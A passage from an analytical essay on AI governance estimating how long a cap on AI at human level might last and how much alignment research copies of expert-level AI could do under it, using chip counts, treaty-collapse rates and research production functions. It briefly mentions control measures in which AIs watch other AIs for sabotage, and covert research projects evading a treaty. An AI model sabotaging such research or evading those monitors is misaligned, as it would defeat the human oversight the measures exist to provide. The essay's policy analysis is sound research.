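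Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence for the scores. When he replaces them with risks from his own simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the pause works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a milder 28% risk from racing, the deal is worth so little that it fails almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost. These dates vary too much to use as values of D. But the window shrinks in every variant that has one, which justifies a collapse rate that rises with compute.

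### Whether human level is a hard place to stop

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, July 2026) gives four reasons to expect trouble with a cap at human level. Dickens defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans.

The first point on his list is that human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby hard against stopping. This is probably true, though a human-level cap, unlike an earlier pause, would let them keep selling human-level AI. 80,000 Hours describes the economy roughly doubling every year under Plan A. With earnings from that growth, companies could live with a cap more easily, but they could also spend more on fighting it.

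His argument about secret research is stronger. AI that speeds up safety work can also speed up capabilities work, probably by more, because AI does best at tasks with measurable results. If one person in a garage with the latest model could replace a team of PhDs, forbidden research would be harder to catch. But in the online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world already full of expert-level AI, whereas under a much earlier pause it might be the first to automate AI research. A human-level cap thus makes secret research easier but, in this respect, less rewarding.

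Dickens also doubts that anyone under the pressure developers face would rationally weigh the certain loss from stopping against the possible catastrophe from continuing. He is thinking mainly of companies that stop on their own. Recent behaviour gives him some support. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. Under a treaty, the same bias could affect the companies' advice on whether it was safe to lift the cap. Lifting it too early on poor evidence would end D just as a withdrawal would.

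Finally, he thinks human-level AI would change society so much that plans made beforehand might no longer fit. That widens the range for D but doesn't obviously lower the central estimate.

Dickens also notes that the public already dislikes AI, and that job losses could create enough political will to outweigh the money. According to 80,000 Hours, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But D depends on whether that feeling lasts. In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the government pays a dividend that Alexander says rises with compute, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Voters on such an income might still oppose smarter AI, but they would have a strong interest in more compute, which shortens the window.

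No data support these arguments. Someone persuaded by Dickens might double the starting rate from 5% to 10%, and someone persuaded by his counterpoint might leave it unchanged. He also concedes that AI may already have reached human level by the time governments are ready to pause "ASAP", in which case the easier option will no longer be available.

### Weaker brakes and a much stronger one

In late November 2026 Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build its successors. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's modelling of this proposal and two smaller measures. The figures are medians from wide distributions, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

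| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay. During a waiting period, AI research continues with slightly older AI models, so the waiting period postpones progress without stopping it.

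At the other extreme, one contributor guessed that restricting chips would buy 15 to 30 years, but no published model supports this. Another contributor to the same discussion of Plan A suggested going further and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. He estimated that rebuilding them and training leading AIs again would then take 10 to 20 years even if the agreement failed. A collapse would therefore lead to a slow restart, whereas the usual danger is a very fast one.

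Better algorithms are the main reason a cap might not last 15 to 30 years. 80,000 Hours compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. One commenter thinks researchers will probably publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, while another estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the second commenter is right, restricting chips would slow algorithmic progress too, and decades of delay would be plausible.

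Neither Lifland's delays nor the 15 to 30 years is a value of D for a human-level cap, which starts only when expert-level AI exists. Lifland's delays change when expert-level AI arrives, and most of the 15 to 30 years would pass before AI reached that level.

### Choosing a low, middle and high D

A simple way to include growing compute is to let the collapse rate rise in proportion to the speed of a secret programme. If that speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan has it, then compute that doubles every year makes the rate double every two years. The chance of surviving to year *t* is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the yearly rates up to then, and adding up these chances gives D as before.

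| Compute under the cap | Starting rate | Expected years, planned 5 | Expected years, planned 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 5% | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| Doubles every year | 5% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Doubles every six months | 5% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Doubles every six months | 10% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Nothing in the historical record tests the proportional rule, and it may overstate the chance of collapse. If compute doubles every year, the rule gives a 49% chance of collapse within five years, while Friedman reports that Plan A gives about the same chance within ten. The difference matters little for a five-year cap, because Plan A's rate would give an expected duration of 4.3 years instead of 4.0.

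- **Low: 2.5 years.** Compute doubles every six months, and the starting rate is 10%, as a rough allowance for the pressures Dickens describes. The result falls between the lifespans of the Iran deal and the 1958 test moratorium.
- **Middle: 4 years.** The cap has a planned term of five years, compute doubles every year, and the revenue pressure and the public's dislike of AI roughly cancel out.
- **High: 8 years.** The cap has a planned term of ten years, and the governments hold compute flat. Cheap monitoring and matched safety research would make this case more likely.

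Anyone using these values has to take M from the same case as D. Holding compute flat gives the longest cap, but it also removes the thirtyfold growth in the AI workforce that makes Plan A's later years so productive. Someone who accepts a delay of 15 to 30 years under a heavy restriction on chips should pair it with the research speed of human researchers helped by AI below expert level.

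## Counting the AI researchers available under a cap

M, the number of field-years of research done per calendar year, starts from a headcount. The unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI labour that does the work of one full-time human researcher. Once a company has one expert-level AI it can run as many copies as its chips allow, so the count begins with chips:

researcher-equivalents = chips × alignment share × copies per chip × hours factor × (1 − discount).

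Suppose that a million chips are available for running models, and that alignment research gets a tenth of them.

| Step | Input | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available for running models | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 chips |
| Share given to alignment | 10% | 100,000 chips |
| Copies per chip, at human speed | 1 | 100,000 copies |
| Hours: 8,760 a year, against a person's 2,000 | × 4.4 | 440,000 full-time workers |
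| Discount for idle time, supervision and failed runs | 77% | about 100,000 researcher-equivalents |

The last two steps cancel in this example, so each copy counts as one human researcher. With a different discount, they would not cancel.

### The chips

AI chips vary a lot in power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. Developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch infers their totals from evidence such as electric power capacity and spending.

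AI companies use only some of their chips for inference, which means running finished models. They use the rest to train new models or run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2025 and used about 480,000 of them for inference. The million inference chips in the example are therefore roughly twice as many as OpenAI used for inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* later estimated OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million, based on the power capacity the company has disclosed.

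### Copies per chip

The number of AI researchers available under a cap is the hardest input to estimate. The fullest attempt is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which compares how many tokens a model produces with how many a person gets through while thinking. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

Chips running large models reach only about 5% to 30% of their peak speed, so OpenAI's 480,000 chips perform around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which works out to between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation based on the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion. Epoch's final estimate is 19 trillion.

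A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing the number of GPT-5 tokens available per day by this figure gives 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a human one. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

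Seven million workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 per chip. Those workers keep eight-hour days, so about five copies per chip running around the clock would match them. An older method assumes that a human-level AI needs as much computation as a human brain, perhaps 10^15 operations a second. By that method, the same chips would support only about 100,000 workers, or 0.2 copies per chip. One copy per chip is about five times the brain-based estimate and a fifth of the token-based one. GPT-5 was well short of expert level, and a better model might need more computation per token or more tokens per task.

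A chip that runs one copy at ten times human speed counts as ten copies here, because the formula measures labour.

Engineers can also measure the number directly. NVIDIA describes a test, AA-AgentPerf, that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set response speed. NVIDIA, which has an interest in the result, reports that its GB300 systems serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. Epoch's index rates a GB300 chip at eight times the capacity of an H200. But when Epoch ran a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the modelled throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index.

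Longer working histories also reduce the number of agents a chip can run at once, because the chip keeps each agent's history in memory. NVIDIA describes requests averaging about 27,000 tokens, while Epoch's index assumes 262,000. A research agent several days into a problem is probably closer to Epoch's figure.

### Hours and discounts

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time researcher works about 2,000 of them, which gives the factor of 4.4. Some analysts use 4.2 because they compare a 168-hour week with a 40-hour one and ignore holidays.

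The 77% discount is an assumption. It would result, for example, if 30% of the time were lost to idleness, a third of the remainder to supervision, and half of the rest to failed runs. That leaves 0.7 × 0.67 × 0.5, or about 23%.

Agents are idle while they wait for an experiment to finish or for a person to answer. Another agent can use the chip in the meantime if one is ready, so chips should be idle less than agents are. Chips also reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed, but the number of copies per chip already reflects this, so subtracting it again here would count it twice.

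Supervising the AIs would take a great deal of labour. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the cost of splitting long tasks into short ones, and assumes that each handover between pieces costs 10% of a person's hourly rate. If that represents six minutes of human time, 100,000 copies working all year in two-hour pieces would need 438 million handovers, which would take 44 million human hours. That is a year's work for about 22,000 people, many times the size of the whole alignment field. AIs would therefore have to do nearly all of the supervising, which would leave fewer of them for research. Control measures, in which AIs watch other AIs for signs of sabotage, would reduce the number further.

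The share of runs that fail depends on how long the tasks are. The same post builds on Toby Ord's finding that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent that finishes a one-hour task half the time finishes a two-hour task a quarter of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time. If *h* is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

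Splitting long tasks into shorter pieces helps a lot, but only if a reviewer catches the pieces that fail. An agent with an *h* of 24 hours fails half of its day-long tasks, but if each task is split into twelve two-hour pieces, it completes 94% of the pieces. Some research problems don't divide neatly, and an agent that starts a later piece lacks whatever earlier agents learned but didn't write down.

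Current models would need a large discount. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch tried six of them on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for employees. AIs at a human-level cap would by definition be better than these, so assuming that half the work is lost may be too pessimistic. Human researchers also abandon projects, so the discount should include only failures beyond the human rate. Wrong results that nobody notices belong in q, the usable share.

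A 50% discount would give about 220,000 researcher-equivalents, and a 90% discount would give 44,000. This fivefold range is much narrower than the range for copies per chip.

### The human field

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, according to a list of AI safety organisations with estimates of their staff. The technical figure was about 300 in 2022. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would be around 750 or 800 now.

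Neither number matches the alignment field exactly. Technical AI safety includes some work that isn't alignment research, which makes 600 too high. But many people outside the dedicated organisations also contribute. In a tally of 954 safety papers from 2026, only 150 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, and the people who wrote the other 804 presumably spend some of their time on safety. A round 1,000 full-time researchers is a reasonable figure for the whole field, which makes a field-year 1,000 researcher-years.

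A workforce of 100,000 researcher-equivalents would be a hundred times the size of today's field, but it would probably make much less than a hundred times the progress.

### Why published counts disagree

Other people have counted AI workers too, and their totals run from the tens of thousands to the billions.

*Compute Forecast* is a supplement to AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. It forecasts that by the end of that year the leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed.

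Li and Bye (October 2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run worldwide. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production, to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, quotes an older estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei's earlier description of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and philanthropist, estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year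 each.

Anthropic's figure is the only one that counts agents in use. In September 2026 it reported 30,000 agents on one of its internal platforms.

| Count | Hardware | Copies or agents | In full-time human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One internal platform | 30,000 | Unknown |
| GPT-4 estimate | OpenAI's, at the time | 300,000 | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, for GPT-5 | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | – | 7 million |
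| Amodei | What it takes to train one model, around 2027 | Millions, at 10–100 times human speed | Tens of millions or more |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's, end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed | 220 million |
| Li and Bye, leading models | World production, 2025–27 | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
| Karnofsky | What it takes to train the first human-level AI | Several hundred million | Over a billion |
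| Li and Bye, a cheap model | World production, 2025–27 | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The last column is in human working hours. Where a source gave only the number of copies, the figure is that number multiplied by the copies' speed and by 4.4. Li and Bye leave speed out of their totals, though they note that agents can work much faster than people.

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates include different amounts of hardware. Anthropic counted one platform, while Li and Bye counted nearly everything the industry will make in three years. The choice of model matters almost as much. On identical chips, Li and Bye get 11 to 58 times as many agents from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, as from the leading models. The numbers are large because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company can run a very large number of copies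 on the chips it used for training.

The other big difference is that every count except Anthropic's measures capacity rather than use. These counts give the number of copies the hardware could run if it did nothing else, and most leave out failed runs and supervision. If alignment got a tenth of Li and Bye's leading-model agents and lost 77% of their work, the 140 to 700 million workers would shrink to 3 to 16 million. That is still 30 to 160 times the 100,000 in the worked example, a figure suited to a cap that arrives soon and covers about as many chips as one or two large companies have now.

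### A cap on ability leaves the numbers free to grow

Unless governments also restrict chips, the number of AI copies keeps rising under a cap, which adds labour for alignment research but also makes the cap harder to maintain.

The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Capacity for running agents has recently grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 while peak 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Newer chips have more memory and faster connections between them, and H100-equivalents don't account for either. A count of AI researchers that grew in line with H100-equivalents would have missed more than half of that year's increase in capacity for running agents.

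Epoch expects this to slow. The move from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, and the move to Nvidia's Vera Rubin should multiply it by about 2.2.

| Computing power under the cap | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Doubles every year | 100,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million |
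| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 100,000 | 330,000 | 3.6 million | 39 million |

With yearly doubling, the average over a full five-year term is about 900,000, nine times the figure on the first day.

Better software can increase the number of AI researchers even if the number of chips stays flat. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises work by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by the growth in chips would double-count some of the gain. But a cap fixes the level of performance, so if prices kept falling at even a fraction of that rate, the same chips would run many more expert-level copies each year. However, governments might restrict research into better algorithms, as MIRI's draft agreement would, and that would slow the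 growth in copies.

Plan A starts from far more hardware than the example does. Its limit for the United States in 2032, three years before the cap, is 5 billion H100-equivalents. If all of those ran models at one copy per chip, a tenth of them would give 500 million researcher-equivalents.

### How much would go to alignment

The share devoted to alignment is a political choice, and people disagree widely about what it should be. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on superintelligence alignment. Fortune reported in May 2024, after the team had broken up, that the team never received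 close to that amount.

Even if kept, a promise of that form would have covered a quickly shrinking share of the company's chips. If a company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a fifth of its 2023 chips is less than 2% of its 2025 chips. For the share to last, it has to be a percentage of the chips the company has at the time.

The main reason to expect alignment to get only a small share of computing power is demand from customers. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Li and Bye estimate that a fifth of the world's computing power, sold at current prices, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, so giving a tenth of it to alignment would cost $1.3 to $2.7 trillion in lost sales. Prices would surely drop as supply grew, though, and in a glut of agents, which Li and Bye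 think is possible, the lost sales would be very small.

Alignment research also needs chips for experiments, as well as for running the AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes how AI companies spend most of their research computing on experiments, data generation and models they never release. If alignment got 10% of all chips and used half of them for experiments, the example would have 50,000 researcher-equivalents instead of 100,000.

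A cap would free up some chips. In Epoch's 2025 estimate, about 56% of OpenAI's computing power went to training and experiments, and much of that work would be pointless or illegal under a cap. Companies that want the cap lifted would also have a reason to pay for the research that could lift it. But they could instead use the spare chips to serve paying customers or to develop cheaper versions of their existing AI.

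The current split of staff gives a rough idea of how many people AI companies assign to safety when nobody makes them assign more. Epoch estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. The 600 technical safety researchers include many who work elsewhere. Very loosely, these figures suggest that about 5% of the companies' staff work on safety.

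Governments could require more, and inspections like Plan A's would let them check. They could also require nothing, as in the tabletop games where AIs did no alignment research. In the example, a 1% share would give 10,000 researcher-equivalents, and a one-third share would give about 330,000.

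## Converting research labour into research progress

The worked example's hundredfold increase in labour would give an M below 100, because researchers working at the same time repeat each other's discoveries, queue for the same equipment and wait for each other's results. Growth economists have an equation for how much this slows progress, and they have fitted it to data ranging from crop yields to chess programs.

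### The research production function

The equation is

dA/dt = *c* × L^λ × A^φ.

- *A* is the stock of knowledge, or how much a field has found out so far. For computer chips, economists use the number of transistors on a chip.
- *dA/dt* is the rate at which that stock grows.
- *L* is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- *λ* (lambda), the returns parameter, sets how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress about 1.4 times as fast.
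- *φ* (phi) sets how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as the microscope did for biology. A negative φ means that the easy discoveries have gone.
- *c* is a constant that depends on the units.

The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to fit it to data, calls it the Jones law of motion.

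At the start of a cap, *A* and *c* are the same whether 1,000 researchers are working or 100,000. They cancel when one rate is divided by the other, which leaves

M = (L / L₀)^λ,

where L₀ is the labour of today's field. The right-hand column below is for a workforce that has doubled five times from the example's 100,000.

| λ | 10 times today's labour | 100 times | 3,200 times |
|---|---|---|---|
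| 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 57 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 430 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3,200 |

A λ below 1 also makes errors in the headcount matter less. The estimates of copies per chip ran from about 0.2 to 5, a 25-fold range, which becomes a fivefold range in M at a λ of 0.5.

### Falling returns to knowledge

M measures research effort, so it does not include φ, which determines how much knowledge a given number of field-years produces. Suppose that alignment has put in 10 field-years so far, and that a five-year cap with an M of 10 adds another 50. If φ is −1, each new discovery is harder in proportion to what the field already knows, and the stock of knowledge, *A*, grows with the square root of accumulated effort. The cap would then multiply total effort by six but knowledge by only about 2.4. After the first 10 field-years, the field would need another 30 to learn as much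 again.

For any φ below 1, knowledge grows with accumulated effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ):

| φ | Growth in knowledge from 10 to 60 field-years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36-fold |
| 0 | 6-fold |
| −1 | 2.4-fold |
| −2.1 | 1.8-fold |

These multiples depend on the unit of knowledge, and alignment doesn't have one. If one person measured knowledge by the number of solved problems and another by the square of that number, they would disagree about φ but agree that a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies the current rate of progress by 100^λ. This is a good reason to keep the estimate in field-years and to deal separately with what those field-years achieve.

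### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) provide the best-known evidence on falling returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They tested an assumption of many growth models, that a constant number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. They divided a technology's yearly growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. To get the effective number of researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. This method counts less talented researchers as less than one full researcher each, because they earn less.

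"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research productivity fell in almost every case studied. In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed level or declined, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity declined in more than 85% of the publicly listed companies sampled.

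They also estimated how quickly returns diminish in each case, assuming that λ is 1. Their measure, β, equals 1 − φ.

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two versions) | −9.9%, −6.2% | 7.2, 4.5 | −6.2, −3.5 |
| Company sales, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

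(According to Erdil and colleagues, the version published in 2020 has 3.1 for the whole economy, which makes φ −2.1.)

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the mildest diminishing returns. Productivity in chip research fell because companies kept adding researchers, not because ideas had run out. With a φ of 0.8, each chip researcher adds more transistors than before, but they are a smaller percentage of a much larger total. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Alignment needs answers to a list of problems rather than exponential growth, so the 41-fold decline doesn't mean that an alignment idea is 41 times harder to find than it was.

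### How large is lambda?

Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 because their wage adjustment already allows for weaker recruits, a lower λ would change the size of the decline but not its direction, and economists have not agreed on a value. They used 0.75 as a check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adopts that 0.75, with a β of 2.4, to project how fast technology would advance with many AI researchers, though neither number is a measurement.

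Measuring λ is hard because research effort and technology usually grow together. If both rise steadily, a high λ with steeply falling returns fits the data about as well as a low λ with mildly falling returns. In the American data, Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the two series, so 67 years of figures contain about as much information as three independent observations. Their best fit for λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. They could not rule out zero, which would mean that adding researchers makes no difference.

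The estimate was better for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change by playing thousands of games. Effort and progress moved more independently in the Stockfish data, and the estimate of λ was 0.39 ± 0.08. But effort was measured by the number of tests completed each day, so this is really a return to running more experiments. Developers may also have run more tests when the program was improving quickly, which would bias the result.

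In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled many earlier estimates of λ and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values in studies that measured research by labour. They also found some evidence of publication bias. With 100 times the labour, a λ of 0.2 gives an M of 2.5, the chess value gives 6, and 0.75 gives 32.

Bloom and colleagues expect λ to be lower when research expands suddenly, as it would in going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 within a few years, because duplication is worse. Copies of one AI model may also duplicate more work than people do, since they tend to have the same ideas. On the other hand, a human field that grows a hundredfold has to hire less able people, while copies of an AI are all equally able, which would raise λ. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 seems reasonable for alignment. The midpoint of 0.5 is higher than the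 chess estimate and the pooled average, so a value nearer 0.25 makes more sense for anyone who trusts those more.

λ also affects whether a cap gains from letting the number of chips grow. With a starting collapse rate of 5%, the planned ten-year cap lasts 7.9 years on average if compute stays flat and only 5.0 if compute doubles every year, but in the second case the AI workforce doubles every year too.

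| λ | Field-years with flat compute | Field-years with compute doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 200 |

These totals weight each year's research by the chance that the cap is still in place. At 0.25, letting compute grow adds only four field-years and makes an early collapse much more likely.

### AI software research

The nearest field to alignment with any numbers is research on making AI software more efficient. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* set out a model of it with eight parameters. Thomas Kwa, who built it, wanted a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model. Its core is the same production function with a second input:

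dS/dt = (L / (1 − *f*))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the effective labour. The exponent on labour, α, corresponds to λ. Kwa puts α between about 0.1 and 0.35 and α + ζ between 0.8 and 1, but calls these values "basically educated guesses".

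In this model, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra chips speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 to 5. If chips also increase a hundredfold, the factor is 40 to 100. Labour has a low exponent because it is only one of two inputs, and each contributes much less without the other.

The AI Futures Project's model makes labour and compute harder to substitute for each other than Kwa's formula does. If labour accounts for a quarter of the research input, a hundredfold increase in labour with compute held fixed multiplies the combined input by 2.4 under the model's central assumption and by 3.2 under Kwa's formula. Even unlimited labour would multiply it by only 6.8 in the AI Futures Project's model, whereas Kwa's formula has no ceiling. Kwa thinks the difference matters little in practice, since he expects the ratio of labour to compute to change by a factor of only 10 to 100.

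The labour exponent can also be estimated from spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that spends its research budget efficiently will divide it between inputs in proportion to their exponents. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would put the labour exponent near the top of Kwa's range. It calls the direct evidence on whether labour can replace compute inconclusive.

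They also estimate that the return to research, λ/β, is about 1 for AI software, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the whole US economy, the ratio is about 0.3. If the ratio for AI software is 1, φ is positive at any λ below 1, and each field-year yields more knowledge than the last. But the estimates of yearly efficiency gains they list range from 1.5-fold for training small models to tenfold for the whole development process, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

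They mainly ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no increase in human labour or chips. They calculate that research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% for every point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Productivity has recently risen by about 9% a point, though they think the figure is increasing. A cap stops this feedback loop by holding capability steady. The 9% figure still affects the subtraction in the formula, because if it stayed that low, a race from expert-level AI to superintelligence would take longer, and more alignment research would happen without a cap.

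### Work that does not speed up

Some parts of research may not go faster however many AIs there are. An experiment may need a long training run, and a person may have to read the result before anyone acts on it. If a share *u* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*) / *s*).

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit the total speed-up. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose experiments and human review make up 20% of alignment work and take as long as before, while everything else goes 100 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days would need 20 days for the slow part and 0.8 for the rest. The total speed-up is 100/20.8, or 4.8, and an infinitely fast AI could raise it only to 5.

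The table applies the same formula to the speed-ups that 100 times the labour would give.

| Share of work that stays slow | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

If a fifth of the work does not speed up with more labour, λ matters much less than it seemed to, and flat compute now yields more than growing compute. At a λ of 0.5, the planned ten-year cap yields 28 field-years with flat compute and 21 with doubling compute, unless the extra chips speed up that fifth of the work.

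The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of work. Kwa makes the same assumption in his model and describes it as deliberately conservative. In practice researchers would plan around the slow steps, for example by running a smaller experiment or having people check only a sample of results. Governments could also pay for more of whatever was in short supply, which would be one of the most productive uses of money under a cap. If three times as many reviewers and experimental chips made the slow fifth of the work go three times faster, the total speed-up in the 100-day project would rise from 4.8 to 13.

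An estimate of λ from a real field already includes the time that researchers there spent waiting for equipment and colleagues. Someone who uses 0.2 from the pooled studies and also assumes that a fifth of the work is stuck would therefore count bottlenecks twice. The formula should be used with a higher λ, such as 0.5 or 0.75, that allows only for duplicated effort.

### Is alignment short of researchers or short of chips?

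Extra AI researchers help most if a shortage of labour is holding alignment back. The field has only about 1,000 people, and much of its work has had little attention. It is also young, and young fields sometimes get easier before they get harder. For example, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity in two areas of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell.

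Some alignment research also needs hardly any chips. Conceptual research, which people judge mainly by argument because no experiment or proof settles it, takes little more than thinking and writing, as does mathematical work on what it would mean for an AI to be honest. AI capabilities probably can't improve for long without large experiments, so labour should count for more in alignment than in Kwa's model.

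Empirical research, whose claims people can test by experiment on existing systems, is much more like ordinary AI research. Anyone testing whether a training method prevents deception has to train models with it, probably many times. If the labour exponent for this work is 0.25 and the compute exponent is 0.65, both within Kwa's ranges, then 100 times the labour with the same number of experimental chips gives an M of 3.2. With ten times as many experimental chips as well, M would be about 14. The chips that a cap would free up could make that possible.

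A low labour exponent also means that running fewer AI researchers slows progress less. At an exponent of 0.25, moving half of the AI researchers' chips to experiments reduces the contribution of labour by only 16%, compared with 41% at 0.75. A mostly empirical alignment programme should therefore run far fewer copies than its chips allow and use the remaining chips for experiments.

To find out whether researchers or compute are the scarcer input, Cunningham and colleagues suggest simply asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. Their proposal was about capabilities research at AI companies, but the same questions would work for the heads of alignment teams. The answers would be rough, but better than exponents borrowed from another field.

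### Two reasons to expect less

The production function assumes that progress in a field can be measured. Chip designers count transistors, and Stockfish's developers count games won. Alignment researchers can measure a few things, such as how often users get round a model's restrictions, but they have no agreed measure of progress towards making a superintelligence safe.

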